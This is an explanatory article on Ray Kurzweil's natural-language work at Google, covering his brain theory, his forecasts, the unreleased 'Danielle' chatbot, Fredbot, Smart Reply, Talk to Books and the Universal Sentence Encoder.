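# Ray Kurzweil's language-understanding promises at Google and the "Danielle" chatbot

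## What did Kurzweil join Google to do?

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and author, joined Google in December 2012 to work on natural language understanding, which means getting computers to work with the meaning of a text and not only its words. He was already well known for predictions with specific dates, above all that computers will match human intelligence by 2029. In May 2016 he said his team expected to release chatbots that year, including one that would talk like Danielle, the heroine of his then-unpublished novel. His team did release a new version of Smart Reply, which suggests short answers to emails, and Talk to Books, a tool for searching passages in books. Other teams built the large language models that people now talk to, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next.

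Much of Kurzweil's earlier work also dealt with language. At 14 he designed software that wrote music, and he later invented the first machine to read print aloud to blind people, he recalled in the announcement reproduced in 9to5Google's *Futurist Ray Kurzweil joins Google* (2012). The Next Web's *Renowned futurist Ray Kurzweil joins Google to work on machine learning* (2012) also lists the flatbed scanner, text-scanning software and a music synthesizer among his inventions. He developed speech recognition systems in the 1980s and 1990s. He published a book of forecasts, *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, in 1990, and followed it with *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in 1999 and *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005. In 1990 he predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and IBM's Deep Blue did so in 1997.

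Kurzweil started at Google as a director of engineering on Monday 17 December 2012. Larry Page, the company's co-founder, had offered him the job. The two had worked together on special projects over several years and often talked about artificial intelligence. According to Kurzweil in The Japan Times in February 2014, Page said "Do it here" and promised him the independence of his own company with Google's resources behind it. Kurzweil added that he had no particular instructions beyond helping to bring natural language understanding to Google. Because the brief was so broad, his own statements are the best guide to what he meant to do.

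### The theory he brought with him

Five weeks before he started, Kurzweil had published *How to Create a Mind*, which sets out how he thought the brain works and how an engineer might copy it. The book is about the neocortex, the thin, folded outer layer of the mammalian brain. Kurzweil told O'Keefe (2013), in *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?*, that all of the neocortex runs the same algorithm, whereas many neuroscientists hold that different regions of it work in different ways. In his account, the neocortex consists of a module of roughly 100 neurons repeated about 300 million times, and each module's only job is to recognise a pattern.

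Kurzweil explained the mechanism on NPR in December 2012 using the word "apple". Modules at the bottom of the hierarchy respond to simple shapes, such as the crossbar in a capital A. A module that detects its crossbar sends a high probability up to a module for the whole letter, which in turn signals a module for the word. Signals also travel down, so if a smudge hides one letter, the word module can signal which letter to expect. Many levels higher, modules combine sight, smell and hearing, and a man recognises that his wife has entered the room. The modules for "that's funny" and "that's ironic" are at the top. He holds that these are no more sophisticated than the crossbar modules, only higher in the hierarchy.

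In this theory, the wiring inside each module stays fixed while experience changes the connections between modules, so each person builds their own hierarchy, about one level at a time. Kurzweil's favourite evidence was that V1, the region where signals from the eyes arrive, processes high-level language in people blind from birth. This is good evidence that one region can do another's job, but weaker evidence that a single algorithm does every job.

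For the software version, Kurzweil used the hierarchical hidden Markov model, a speech recognition method he said he had helped pioneer. A hidden Markov model treats a recording as the product of a chain of states that nobody can observe, such as the sounds a speaker intended. Each state has a probability of leading to each other state and of producing each observation, and the program uses these probabilities to find the chain most likely to have produced the recording. In the hierarchical form, a state can contain a smaller chain, as a phrase contains words and a word contains sounds.

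Kurzweil interviewed himself on the *About The Author* page of *How to Create a Mind* and gave reasons why such programs still fell short of people. He said most computers were too slow, putting the brain at about 10<sup>14</sup> calculations per second and a desktop machine at 10<sup>10</sup>. Most of the models also had fairly fixed connections, whereas the brain builds its own hierarchy. He added that even a perfect copy of the neocortex would be useless without an education. In the book, he had a rather low opinion of neural networks, the family of methods from which large language models later came.

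A company like Google could help with the education. In *How to Make a Mind*, a magazine extract from the book, Kurzweil (2013) proposed starting with networks that had already learned to recognise speech, printed characters and the structures of language. The system would then read the same documents repeatedly, gaining about one conceptual level each time. A "critical-thinking module" would run in the background, look for contradictory ideas and try to reconcile them. Another module would take open questions from one discipline and search for answers in others. He noted that the web offered billions of pages to read.

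Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, attacked the theory in The New Yorker under the title *Ray Kurzweil's Dubious New Theory of Mind*, and then discussed his criticisms with Danaylov (2012) in *Gary Marcus on AI*. Marcus argued that little about the theory was new except its name. He said it resembled the neocognitron, a 1980 model of vision, and was even closer to computer designer Jeff Hawkins's "hierarchical temporal memory". He wanted to see a working computer model, and pointed out that programmers had already built many machines along similar lines, often with poor results.

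Kurzweil had already answered a related criticism in the book. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen had called systems such as Watson brittle and unable to generalise. (Watson is the IBM computer that beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011.) Allen also argued that evolution had shaped every structure in the brain for a particular task, so understanding the brain would be very slow. Kurzweil replied that Watson's supposedly narrow domain included all of Wikipedia, and that the brain grows from a fairly small amount of information, the 25 million bytes of the genome. Ridley, a science writer who liked the book, found the reply persuasive. It has some force against Allen, because so little information can hardly specify each structure separately, but it doesn't provide the working model that Marcus asked for.

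Neuroscientists objected to the biology. Christof Koch, of the Allen Institute for Brain Science, reviewed the book for *Science* in February 2013, and Scientific American's *Neuroquotes of the Month...Maybe the Year* reprinted the harshest passages. Koch accused Kurzweil of confusing basic parts of the brain and wrote that brains consist of hundreds of distinct types of nerve cell, not billions of identical blocks. This mattered less for the job at Google than Marcus's complaint, because an engineer can write a good program based on a bad theory of the brain, but a method that had often disappointed in earlier machines was a risk to the project.

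### What he said he would build

Kurzweil had been predicting smarter search for years before Google hired him to work on it. According to Speech Technology's *Speech Pioneer Ray Kurzweil Joins Google*, he described search engines in a 2008 conference speech that would act like little assistants and offer information without being asked. In his 2012 self-interview for *How to Create a Mind*, he wrote that within three to five years, question-answering systems would really work and search engines would be based on understanding each page, not just its keywords. Some systems would answer people's questions before they asked, by listening in on their spoken and written conversations.

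Kurzweil described the job more modestly in an email to Speech Technology around the time he started. He wrote that he would get computers to understand the meaning of natural language and use that "to enhance Google applications, such as search and question answering". At that point he expected the work to reach the public through Google's existing products, and he did not mention a separate chatbot.

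Kurzweil's aims grew over the following year. In *Q&A* (2013), an interview from 23 January, he said he wanted computers to read billions of web and book pages, at least on some level, and to learn each user's concerns. TechRadar's *Google, Ray Kurzweil developing 'ambitious' intelligent A.I. search tech* covered a video interview from the same month and described search engines that would answer questions before anyone asked them.

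In February 2014, Kurzweil spoke about the project at a Wall Street Journal conference in San Diego. He said Google's engine rated a page as important if many other pages linked to it, and that he was working on one that would understand what the pages contained. A user could ask it a paragraph-long question, and it might reply with questions or monitor for new material on a research project. Rosenbush reported in *Google’s Ray Kurzweil Envisions New Era of Search* that Kurzweil expected noticeable advances within five to eight years and human-like search by 2029.

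The same month, Kurzweil gave the Guardian his most ambitious account, which Search Engine Land's *Ray Kurzweil’s Job At Google* quoted at length. He wanted computers to read "everything on the web and every page of every book" and then hold an intelligent dialogue with the user. He also wanted to go beyond Watson, which had read about 200 million pages, to a system that would read tens of billions. He said Watson's understanding was weak, too. If it reads that John sold his red Volvo to Mary, it does not understand that Mary now owns the car. His team would try to teach a computer that kind of knowledge.

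This is hard to reconcile with what he wrote in 2012. When critics complained that Watson worked by statistical probabilities and had no true understanding, Kurzweil replied that the same argument would deny understanding to the human brain. He later dismissed Watson's reading as "a sort of pattern matching", even though he believes that thought consists of recognising patterns. He may have meant only that Watson's hierarchy of patterns stopped too low, but he never said how much understanding would count as success.

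The 2029 forecast has a clearer criterion for success because it refers to the Turing test, in which a judge converses in text with a machine and a human and tries to tell which is which. Kurzweil has predicted since 1999 that computers will reach human-level language ability and pass a valid Turing test by 2029. Another company's machine could fulfil the forecast. Kurzweil predicts that the Singularity, his name for the merging of human and machine intelligence, will come in 2045, though some press reports from 2014 date it to 2029.

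Kurzweil expected the hard part of the test to be emotional. He told O'Keefe that being funny, being sexy and expressing love convincingly were the cutting edge of human intelligence. He also wrote that the machine would need a fictional life story and would have to hide most of what it knew, because anything with Watson's knowledge would immediately be recognized as a machine.

None of these statements specifies how a computer should produce its side of a dialogue. A retrieval system answers by choosing from existing sentences, while a generative system composes new text word by word. Asked for the main themes of *A Tale of Two Cities*, a retrieval system would look for a sentence where a critic had listed them, and a generative system would write its own list. Kurzweil used the same novel to illustrate Watson's limits. He thought a modified Watson could report the themes if it found documents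 that discussed them, but could not work them out from the book alone. A program that composes a new sentence about the themes has not necessarily worked them out either, since it may only be rewording a critic.

Some of Kurzweil's statements from these years are easier to hold him to than others. They include predictions with dates, predictions without dates, and descriptions of what he was trying to do.

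| When | Statement | Kind | Due | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Question answering that really works; search that understands pages; answers before the question | Dated forecast | 2015–2017 | How to Create a Mind |
| December 2012 | Search engines that read for meaning "very soon" | Undated forecast | None | NPR |
| About the time he started | Language understanding to improve Google's search and question answering | Aim | None | Speech Technology |
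| January 2013 | Computers that read billions of pages and know the user's concerns | Aim | None | *Q&A* |
| February 2014 | Search noticeably more human-like in five to eight years | Dated forecast | 2019–2022 | Rosenbush |
| February 2014 | Human-like search | Dated forecast | 2029 | Rosenbush |
| February 2014 | Read the whole web and every book, converse with the user, go beyond Watson | Aim | None | Search Engine Land |

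Even the search forecasts with dates are hard to score, because Google had already made some of the predicted progress. Search Engine Land pointed out in 2014 that a user could ask Google how old Barack Obama was and then "How tall is he?", and the engine would correctly take "he" to mean Obama. A generous judge could have called that a noticeable advance in understanding before Kurzweil's five to eight years had properly begun.

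## What did he promise about "Danielle" in 2016, and was it released?

At a conference where Kurzweil was speaking through a telepresence robot, an audience member asked when people would be able to have meaningful conversations with an artificial intelligence. He said this was very relevant to his work at Google, where his team was developing chatbots, among other things. "We expect to release some chatbots you can talk to later this year," he added.

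The Verge reported the answer from a video on 27 May 2016, in an article that MacSurfer reproduces. Engadget's *Google and Ray Kurzweil are making chatbots together* covered it the same day. Both called the event a Singularity conference, and 33rd Square's *Ray Kurzweil Working on Advanced Chatbot for Google* (2016) identified it as Exponential Manufacturing. According to these reports, Kurzweil made four claims that people could later check:

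- His team expected to release some chatbots before the end of 2016.
- One of them would be Danielle, and it would draw on the character's dialogue in his novel.
- Anyone would be able to make a chatbot by giving it a large sample of their writing, such as a blog. It would adopt their "style, personality, and ideas".
- Human-level conversation would have to wait until 2029, but "interesting conversations" would come sooner.

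Kurzweil said "we expect to release", which is weaker than "we will release", but The Verge wrote that the chatbot would come out later that year. He was answering a question, not launching a product, and the reports give no launch date or app. Still, he ran the team and was talking about the next seven months, so he had a much better basis for this prediction than for his forecasts about the whole field. Only the first and last claims had dates. He didn't say that Danielle would be among the first chatbots to appear, so a later release would still have kept that part of the promise.

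He may have mentioned the project earlier that spring. The *Playboy* interview (Hochman, 2016) describes a series of chatbots with different personalities. But the surviving copy is an edited repost that gives Kurzweil's age as 70. He was 68 when the interview came out in April 2016, so the line about chatbots could have been added later.

### What his team was building

Kurzweil hinted at how the chatbots would work. 33rd Square paraphrased him as saying that a chatbot needs to take in enough text to have "enough answers to create an illusion of natural conversation". That sounds like a retrieval system working from a person's own writing.

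His team was working on a program of roughly this kind. On 1 June 2016, five days after the news reports, he and five colleagues posted *Conversational Contextual Cues* (Al-Rfou, Pickett and colleagues, 2016), a paper on choosing replies to suit a particular person. They trained their program on comments from the discussion site Reddit, drawn from the 2.1 billion they had collected.

The program turns each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for related texts. It also learns a list of 300 numbers for each of 400,000 frequent Reddit users, which can capture their interests, opinions and style. A neural network then uses the latest message, the earlier conversation and the user's list to estimate how likely each candidate reply is to be the real one, and the program picks the most likely. For example, if the message is "Are you going to watch the bulls?", the program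 ranks a reply about watching on TV higher if the conversation has mentioned living in Chicago, and a reply about visiting a farm higher if it has mentioned living in a village.

Al-Rfou and colleagues tested the program by hiding the real reply among 99 random ones. It found the real reply 49% of the time using only the latest message, 56% when it also had the earlier conversation, 61% when it instead had the user's identity, and 64% when it had both. A commenter under Slashdot's *Ray Kurzeil's Google Team Is Building Intelligent Chatbots* had complained that they had never seen a chatbot look much deeper than the previous line. These results show that Kurzweil's team was working on that problem.

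The test was much easier than holding a conversation, because a random comment is usually about something else. The program also had a lot of writing to learn from, since even the least active of the 400,000 users had posted 922 comments. Danielle does not appear in the paper, so any connection with her is a guess. If her chatbot had worked by choosing lines from the novel, it would probably have run out of suitable answers quickly, because one character's dialogue covers few of the things people might ask about.

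The team also worked on a generative system. *Generating High-Quality and Informative Conversation Responses with Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (Shao, Gouws and colleagues, 2017) presented the results in January 2017, just after the promised year ended. Kurzweil and his co-authors, several of whom came from Google Brain, another of the company's research groups, wrote that existing systems gave short, bland replies and often stopped making sense when pushed to say more. One of their examples was "I don't own a gun, but I do own a gun."

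Their solution was to write each reply in pieces of up to about ten words. For each piece, the program draws two candidates partly at random, then compares how likely each is after the user's message with how likely it is after 15 unrelated messages. It keeps the candidate that fits the user's message better relative to the others. A phrase like "I don't know" scores badly because it could follow almost anything.

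The replies got longer and people rated them more highly, but they were still odd. Given the prompt "I think you're a little crazy", the program answered, "I am, actually. I don't think I'm crazy though. I certainly am." Two of the three raters called this acceptable and one called it mediocre, and it came from examples the team had selected for quality. The program also answered each message without considering the rest of the conversation. If the team had nothing better in private, it had good reason not to release a talking character at the end of 2016.

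### Did anything come out that year?

Kurzweil spoke at the Techonomy conference on 9 November 2016. In the transcript, Worth's *The Evolution Revolution*, the moderator asked what he was mainly working on, and he said he was still working on natural language understanding and on ways for computers to learn from less data. People can learn something after hearing it once or twice, he said, but neural networks needed about a billion examples. He said Google had plenty of text, but nobody had labelled it with its meaning. In the long term, he wanted to improve translation as well as search.

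He didn't mention chatbots in that conversation, and Danielle came up only as the heroine of his novel. Nobody asked him about his May statement, so his silence doesn't prove that the project had ended. But if a release had been weeks away, a question about his current work would have been an obvious chance to mention it.

The moderator also asked whether Kurzweil was involved in products like Google Home, a speaker that people talk to, which had just started shipping. He said that his research team was working on the general problem of language and was "involved in language tasks". His answer matters for a charitable reading of his promise, because Google launched two products in 2016 that could count as chatbots you can talk to: Google Assistant, which ran on Google Home, and Allo, a messaging app with the Assistant built in. Kokalitcheva (2015), in *Google Is Working On Another Messaging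 App*, had reported the previous December that Google was trying to build a messaging app that let people talk to robots.

Kurzweil was talking about his own team, which counts against this reading. There is no known evidence that his team built either product, and his answer about Google Home is too vague to show whether the team helped. Even if it contributed a lot, that would fulfill only his promise to release some chatbots in 2016, because neither product had Danielle's persona or turned a person's blog into a chatbot.

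He had another chance to claim success in November 2017, at the event recorded in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and its Impact on Society*. Nicholas Thompson, the editor of Wired, asked when his own phone would be better than him at holding a conversation. Kurzweil said that conversational technologies already existed and gave Smart Reply as an example from his team's work. He again didn't mention Danielle or chatbots. Smart Reply is a poor match for what he described in 2016, because the user doesn't talk to it.

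### What happened to Danielle?

There is no sign that Danielle was released, in 2016 or since, or that Kurzweil's team released a tool for making a chatbot from your own writing.

In a March 2023 Wall Street Journal article, also published by Fox Business as *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, Miles Kruppa and Sam Schechner traced Google's chatbot efforts back to Kurzweil's hiring. They wrote that he had begun working on several chatbots, including Danielle, but they attributed this to his own later statements, so it is not independent evidence of how far the work got. Kurzweil declined to be interviewed, and they don't explain what happened to Danielle.

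Safety concerns explain why Google held back Meena and LaMDA, two later chatbots from other teams. A former product manager said that Google's leaders refused to release Meena because it didn't meet the company's AI principles on safety and fairness. The same explanation doesn't fit Danielle as well, because Google announced those principles in 2018, and Kurzweil had expected to release his chatbots in 2016.

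Some Google employees were also worried about Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew in 2016 after users got it to express support for Adolf Hitler. This concern fits the dates better. But Tay had already failed when Kurzweil made his promise, and he still expected a release that year. Engadget's report on Danielle expressed the hope that it wouldn't turn out the same way. Tay could have made his superiors more cautious than he was, but there is no direct evidence of that.

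Business Insider's *Two Google engineers built a ChatGPT-like AI chatbot years ago* (2023) summarised the Journal's article and put Kurzweil's hiring under a heading about Google thwarting its own AI efforts since 2012. It gives no evidence that the company blocked his chatbot, though readers could easily conclude this from the heading. The team may have decided that the chatbot wasn't good enough, or Kurzweil may have lost interest.

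### The novel and its delays

The novel came out on 23 April 2019. *Danielle* (Kurzweil, 2019) tells the story of a brilliant girl who uses technology to solve the world's biggest problems. Her sister Claire, whom the family adopted from Haiti after the earthquake, narrates it. Kurzweil told the Techonomy audience that Danielle cures cancer, brings peace to the Middle East and becomes China's first democratically elected president at 15. According to Hochman, the ideas came from fantasies Kurzweil had about Danielle while falling asleep. In the preface, Kurzweil calls the book a thought experiment about what would happen if such a person existed.

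A chatbot could have imitated the way Danielle talks without having any of her abilities. In 2016 the public couldn't have judged even the imitation, because nobody outside Kurzweil's circle had read the novel. The novel's publication would have been a natural time to release the chatbot. The publisher instead promoted 24 illustrations by Kurzweil's daughter Amy, a website and two companion works. One of the companion works, *A Chronicle of Ideas*, explains 282 concepts from the story and is twice as long as the novel, according to Amy Kurzweil.

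The book was also late. In November 2016, Kurzweil said that WordFire would publish *Danielle* in 2017, but it didn't do so until April 2019. At the same event, he said that *The Singularity Is Nearer*, the sequel to his 2005 book, should appear in 2018. When Lex Fridman interviewed Kurzweil on his podcast in 2022, Fridman said the sequel would "hopefully be out next year". It was published in 2024.

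Kurzweil misjudged the publication date of one of his own books by six years. Authors often miss deadlines, and publishers also influence the dates, but he had more control over his books than over what Google released. His error is a good reason not to put much weight on "later this year".

### The chatbot of Fredric Kurzweil

One of the Slashdot commenters thought it would be interesting to talk to a chatbot fed with a dead person's writing. In 2016, Kurzweil started making one from the papers of his father, Fredric, a conductor and pianist from Vienna who fled the Nazis in 1938 and died in 1970, when Kurzweil was 22. The chatbot, called Fredbot, is the closest known thing to what Kurzweil had described at the conference.

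The cartoonist Amy Kurzweil helped with the project and wrote about it in her graphic memoir *Artificial* (2023). She went through boxes of her grandfather's documents in a storage unit and transcribed what she found. The family digitised thousands of these documents, including lecture notes, love letters and letters asking for work, according to an NPR report on KPBS, *Using AI, cartoonist Amy Kurzweil connects with deceased grandfather in 'Artificial'*.

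In The Rumpus' *AI as Memoir*, Amy Kurzweil describes Fredbot as a memoir with several authors, among them Fredric, Ray Kurzweil, herself and "many Google engineers". So people at Google did help Ray Kurzweil build a chatbot that talks like a particular person, but they didn't build it for the public. KPBS reported in October 2023 that it was still not publicly available, and Amy Kurzweil said that even she had no direct access to it.

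Sources disagree about whether Fredbot wrote its own sentences. KPBS described a retrieval system, in which the user typed a question on a web page and the program answered with relevant lines that Fredric had written. When Amy asked what Fredric loved most about music, it returned a sentence about melody being what people remember and whistle. Stanford Magazine wrote in *Hello Again* (2024) that Fredbot "will write in the voice of his father", which suggests a generative system. KPBS is more convincing because its reporter interviewed both Kurzweils and gave an example, while Stanford Magazine mentioned the chatbot only briefly in a review of the book.

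Ray Kurzweil was pleased with the result. He told NPR that you could ask it anything and that its answers resembled what he remembered his father saying. His daughter found it "surprising but not endless", because the family had only a limited amount of Fredric's writing. By 2023 she considered the technology outdated.

Fredbot shows that the basic idea could work, at least for a family that wanted to hear from one man. But it took years of archive work and the help of Google engineers, so it was far from a tool that anyone could use with their own blog. Amy Kurzweil has said that her father was supposedly building a chatbot of himself, and that the latest version let people talk with his books. She hadn't tried it because, she said, "he's right there."

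## What did his team release, and how did it work?

The main public releases from Kurzweil's team were a faster version of Smart Reply in 2017 and Talk to Books in 2018. The team also published the Universal Sentence Encoder, a tool for other programmers. All three turn text into embeddings, and none composes sentences.

Other people at Google built the original Smart Reply, which launched in November 2015 in Inbox, an email app for Gmail users. According to Google Research's *Computer, respond to this email* (2015), Bálint Miklós of the Gmail team asked a researcher whether a program could suggest short replies that people could send with a tap. The researcher thought it sounded too much like passing the Turing test, but an engineer on his team, Anjuli Kannan, took it on. The paper about Smart Reply lists 11 authors, and Kurzweil is not one of them. His team made the second version, though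 the World Economic Forum's *Google’s new AI scans thousands of books to answer your questions* (2018) credited it with introducing Smart Reply.

The first version used two neural networks. One took in an email word by word and produced a list of numbers representing its gist, and the other used that list to predict a reply, also word by word. An early prototype suggested "I love you" as a reply to almost any email, because people write it so often that it was a safe guess.

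The second network could have composed its own replies, but its designers restricted it to a list of acceptable ones, drawn from sentences that many users had written. Kannan, Kurach and colleagues (2016) explained in *Smart Reply* that they did this because real emails contain errors like "your the best!" and phrases like "Leave me alone". So even the first Smart Reply was in effect a retrieval system, although Google announced it as a neural network that "writes email".

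Kannan and colleagues reported that people used Smart Reply for 10% of the replies they sent from phones in Inbox. By May 2017 the share was about 12%, according to *Efficient Smart Reply, now for Gmail* (Strope and Kurzweil, 2017). That figure appeared in the announcement of the new version, but it describes Inbox before that version reached Gmail.

### How the new version chose a reply

*Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply* (Henderson, Al-Rfou and colleagues, 2017), which Kurzweil and Miklós co-authored, described the new method. It ranked the replies in a new way but kept the fixed list of replies and most of the surrounding system. One network still estimated whether the user was likely to send a short reply at all, and a final step still removed near-duplicates and made sure the user could say no as well as yes.

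The program splits the email into single words and short phrases. Each has an embedding of 320 numbers, and the program adds these embeddings together. This loses most of the word order, but the phrases preserve some of it. For example, "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same words but different two-word phrases. To see how much of the order survived, the team trained a small network to rebuild sentences from the sums alone. It nearly always predicted the next word with high confidence, even with a vocabulary of hundreds of thousands.

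The sum then goes through a feed-forward network, which passes numbers through a series of layers in one direction, and comes out as a list of 500 numbers, h<sub>x</sub>. A second network does the same for each possible reply and produces h<sub>y</sub>. The score of a reply y to an email x is the dot product of the two lists, which means multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding up the results:

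S(x, y) = h<sub>x</sub> · h<sub>y</sub>

The team collected about 300 million pairs of emails and replies and used 95% of them for training. The program takes a batch of K pairs at a time, for example 50. For each email, it treats the real reply as correct and the other 49 replies in the batch as wrong. It turns the scores into a probability for the real reply:

P(y<sub>i</sub> | x<sub>i</sub>) ≈ e<sup>S(x<sub>i</sub>, y<sub>i</sub>)</sup> / Σ<sub>j</sub> e<sup>S(x<sub>i</sub>, y<sub>j</sub>)</sup>

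Training then adjusts the embeddings and both networks to reduce the average error, J, which is small when the real replies have high probabilities:

J = −(1/K) Σ<sub>i</sub> log P(y<sub>i</sub> | x<sub>i</sub>)

Suppose an email asks, "Did you manage to print the document?" To keep the arithmetic short, give each list two numbers instead of 500, and let the email's list be (2, 1). With invented numbers for three candidate replies, the calculation looks like this:

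| Reply | List | Score | Probability | Adjustment | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It's printed." | (1.5, 0.5) | 3.5 | 61% | −3.0 | 0.5 |
| "Yes, I did." | (1, 1) | 3.0 | 37% | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| "See you on Tuesday." | (−0.5, 1) | 0.0 | 2% | −2.0 | −2.0 |

"Yes, I did." scores 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3. Its probability is e<sup>3</sup> divided by the sum of e<sup>3.5</sup>, e<sup>3</sup> and e<sup>0</sup>, or 20.1 / 54.2, which is about 37%. If this was the real reply, its error is −log 0.37, or about 0.99. Training would change the numbers a little to raise its score relative to the others. If its probability rose to 90%, the error would fall to 0.11.

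The adjustment corrects a side effect of the training. Common replies often turn up in a batch as wrong answers to other people's emails, so the program learns to mark them down and prefers long, specific ones. The first version had the opposite problem with "I love you". Henderson and colleagues solved theirs by adding a bonus for common replies:

Final score = S(x, y) + α log P<sub>LM</sub>(y)

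P<sub>LM</sub>(y) is the probability of the reply according to a separate language model that ignores the email, and α is a weight that the team tuned in live tests. The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so in practice the adjustment lowers the scores of rare replies more than those of common ones. In the example, this moves "Yes, I did." into first place. The real system's top suggestion for the same email also changed, from "It's printed." without the adjustment to "Yes, I did." with it.

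The method was fast because a reply's list of numbers didn't depend on the email, so Google could calculate the lists for all the replies in advance. A new email then needed only one pass through a network and a search for the replies with the highest dot products. The team stored the lists in compressed form, which made the search more than 10 times faster than checking every reply, and it still found 99.89% of the 30 best.

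### Was it better than the first version?

The team tested successive versions on Inbox users and measured how often they clicked the suggestions they saw. Early versions ranked the replies twice, first by dot product and then with a slower network that processed the email and each shortlisted reply together.

| Version | Clicks compared with the original Smart Reply | Response time compared with the original |
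|---|---|---|
| Two rankings | 67% | 10% |
| Bonus for common replies added | 88% | 10% |
| Better training data, and separate scoring of parts of the email | 104% | 10% |
| Slower second ranking removed | 104% | 2% |
| Compressed search added | 104% | 1% |

The final version got 4% more clicks than the original and took a hundredth of the time. The speedup is large enough to be hard to doubt, but the gain in clicks is less certain because Henderson and colleagues reported neither the click rates nor a margin of error. Some of that gain may also have come from the better training data rather than the new method. The largest improvement in clicks came from the bonus for common replies, which does not depend on what the email says.

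Speed mattered because Gmail was much bigger than Inbox. The Kurzweil Library's *Google rolls out new ‘smart reply’ machine-learning email software* (2017) reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said on 17 May 2017 that the new version was going out to more than a billion Gmail users on phones. Strope and Kurzweil said in their announcement that the new version's efficiency had made the rollout feasible.

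Smart Reply used a simple, two-level version of the hierarchy of modules that is the central idea of *How to Create a Mind*. Separate networks scored a reply against the email's body and its subject line, and another network combined the results. Engineers had fixed this structure in advance, which is not how Kurzweil says the brain's hierarchy forms, and the modules were neural networks, not the hidden Markov models he had favoured. Smart Reply's success is therefore weak evidence for his theory of the brain.

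### Talk to Books

Kurzweil presented Talk to Books at the TED conference on 13 April 2018. A user typed a question or a statement, and the program searched more than 100,000 books for sentences that would make a good reply. It displayed these quotations in bold with some of the surrounding text, and the user could see which book each one came from.

Kurzweil and Bernstein (2018), in *Introducing Semantic Experiences with Talk to Books and Semantris*, explained that the team had trained the program on a billion pairs of sentences that resembled conversational exchanges. It used the same method as Smart Reply, but with sentences from books instead of a list of short replies. The same technology powered Semantris, a word game in which the player types a clue and the program ranks the words on the screen by how well they fit the clue.

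The results were uneven. When the World Economic Forum's reporter asked, "How can I stop thinking and fall asleep?", the first answer came from *Self-Hypnosis For Dummies* and suggested reassuring yourself that you would gradually fall asleep. The second came from a guide to college life and recommended thinking about God's protection. A question about what to have for dinner returned a passage from *101 Top Foodie Sex Tips*.

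Kurzweil and Bernstein warned that the program matched single sentences, so it could take a good match out of context. It also didn't rank well-known books higher. The school library guide *Talk to Books by Google*, from CSW Library, described it to students as "more of a creative tool" than a way to find specific answers, because its results didn't depend on whether a book was authoritative. Kurzweil said it was good for exploring ideas and not meant to replace keyword search.

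Google closed Talk to Books in June 2023. Google Research's *How It Works* directed users to Bard, the generative chatbot Google had released that year. Neowin's *Google just added Talk to Books to its ever growing product graveyard* quoted a company statement that the experiment had proved the models effective and that they later powered features in Google Shopping, Maps, Gmail and Hangouts. The statement doesn't name the features, so it's hard to tell how much the work contributed to each product.

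Three people who had worked on Talk to Books or Semantris later used the method in a program that did generate new text. In *Augmenting Poetry Composition with Verse by Verse*, Uthus, Voitovich and Mical (2021) described a tool that suggests lines to people writing poems, in the style of 22 American poets, including Walt Whitman and Emily Dickinson. They trained a generative system on more than a million lines of poetry, made a copy for each poet and trained each copy further on that poet's work. The copies wrote lines in advance, and 26.9 million remained after filtering. When a user writes a line, a retrieval system like Smart Reply's picks the stored lines that would best follow it.

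Given the first line of a real poem, the tool wrote three more. Human judges thought a person had written 47% of the resulting poems, compared with 83% of the real ones. Kurzweil isn't an author of the paper, but the tool partly fulfilled his 2016 promise of imitating a writer's style. It couldn't hold a conversation, though, and users couldn't train it on their own writing.

### The Universal Sentence Encoder

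The team also released a program that other programmers could use to turn an English sentence into an embedding of 512 numbers. *Universal Sentence Encoder* (Cer, Yang and colleagues, 2018) describes the program, which was meant for transfer learning. This means using what a program has learned from a large amount of text to help with a task that has few examples. Kurzweil, a co-author of the paper, had raised this problem of learning from less data in 2016.

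They designed two versions. The more accurate one used a transformer, a type of neural network that represents each word using all the other words in the sentence. Its computing time grows with the square of the sentence's length. The other version averaged the embeddings of words and word pairs, then passed the result through a feed-forward network, so its computing time grows only in proportion to the sentence's length.

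One test was to decide whether phrases from film reviews were positive or negative. With 1,000 labelled examples, a classifier that used the transformer version was right 84.9% of the time. Classifiers that used embeddings of single words were right 66% to 68% of the time with the same examples. A classifier trained from scratch needed all 67,349 examples to reach 84.9%. This was good evidence that the encoder reduced the need for labelled data, at least for simple judgements about short phrases.

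The transformer version could also estimate how similar two sentences were in meaning. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.78 with people's ratings (1 would be perfect agreement), compared with 0.72 for the simpler version.

Cer and colleagues also tested the simpler version for human prejudices. On two of three name tests, it linked European American names with pleasant words much less strongly than GloVe, an earlier set of word embeddings. But it linked young people's names with pleasant words almost as strongly as GloVe did.

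Other researchers adopted the encoder. *DeepEmotex* (2022), for example, used it to classify emotions in text messages. Kurzweil also co-authored *Multilingual Universal Sentence Encoder for Semantic Retrieval* (Yang, Cer and colleagues, 2019), which extended the approach to 16 languages so that a program could compare sentences in different languages.

### How much did these systems understand?

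Strope and Kurzweil themselves asked whether Smart Reply's embeddings reflected "a coarse 'understanding'" of meaning or only patterns of syntax. As evidence of understanding, they reported that the system could find suitable replies containing none of the email's keywords or their synonyms, which a keyword search couldn't do.

Google argued more broadly that the training forces a program to learn about meaning. Google Research's *Semantic Experiences* gives the example of the question "Why don't you come to dinner tonight?" The program has to learn that "sorry, I can't" is a better reply than "The Mets won all three games." According to Google, after enough pairs like this, the program's embeddings contain syntax, meaning and some knowledge of the world.

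But a program can reject the sentence about the Mets just by learning that baseball and dinner invitations are different topics. Random wrong answers, like those in the team's Reddit test, are usually this easy to reject, so the program rarely has to learn finer distinctions, such as whether a reply contradicts the email. Even so, in the same kind of test on emails, Henderson and colleagues' best model ranked the real reply first only 52% of the time. That figure slightly understates the model's ability, since some of the random replies may have been suitable too.

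Henderson and colleagues also set a low standard for understanding, writing that a system shows evidence of it "when it offers useful responses". A program that suggests "Sounds good" in reply to the right emails would meet that standard.

Strope and Kurzweil gave a harder example: "That interesting person at the cafe we like gave me a glance." They said a good reply depends on whether the glance was friendly, and judging this takes knowledge of the world and reasoning. They argued that a program could learn many such distinctions from enough examples, but they didn't show what Smart Reply would suggest as a reply to it.

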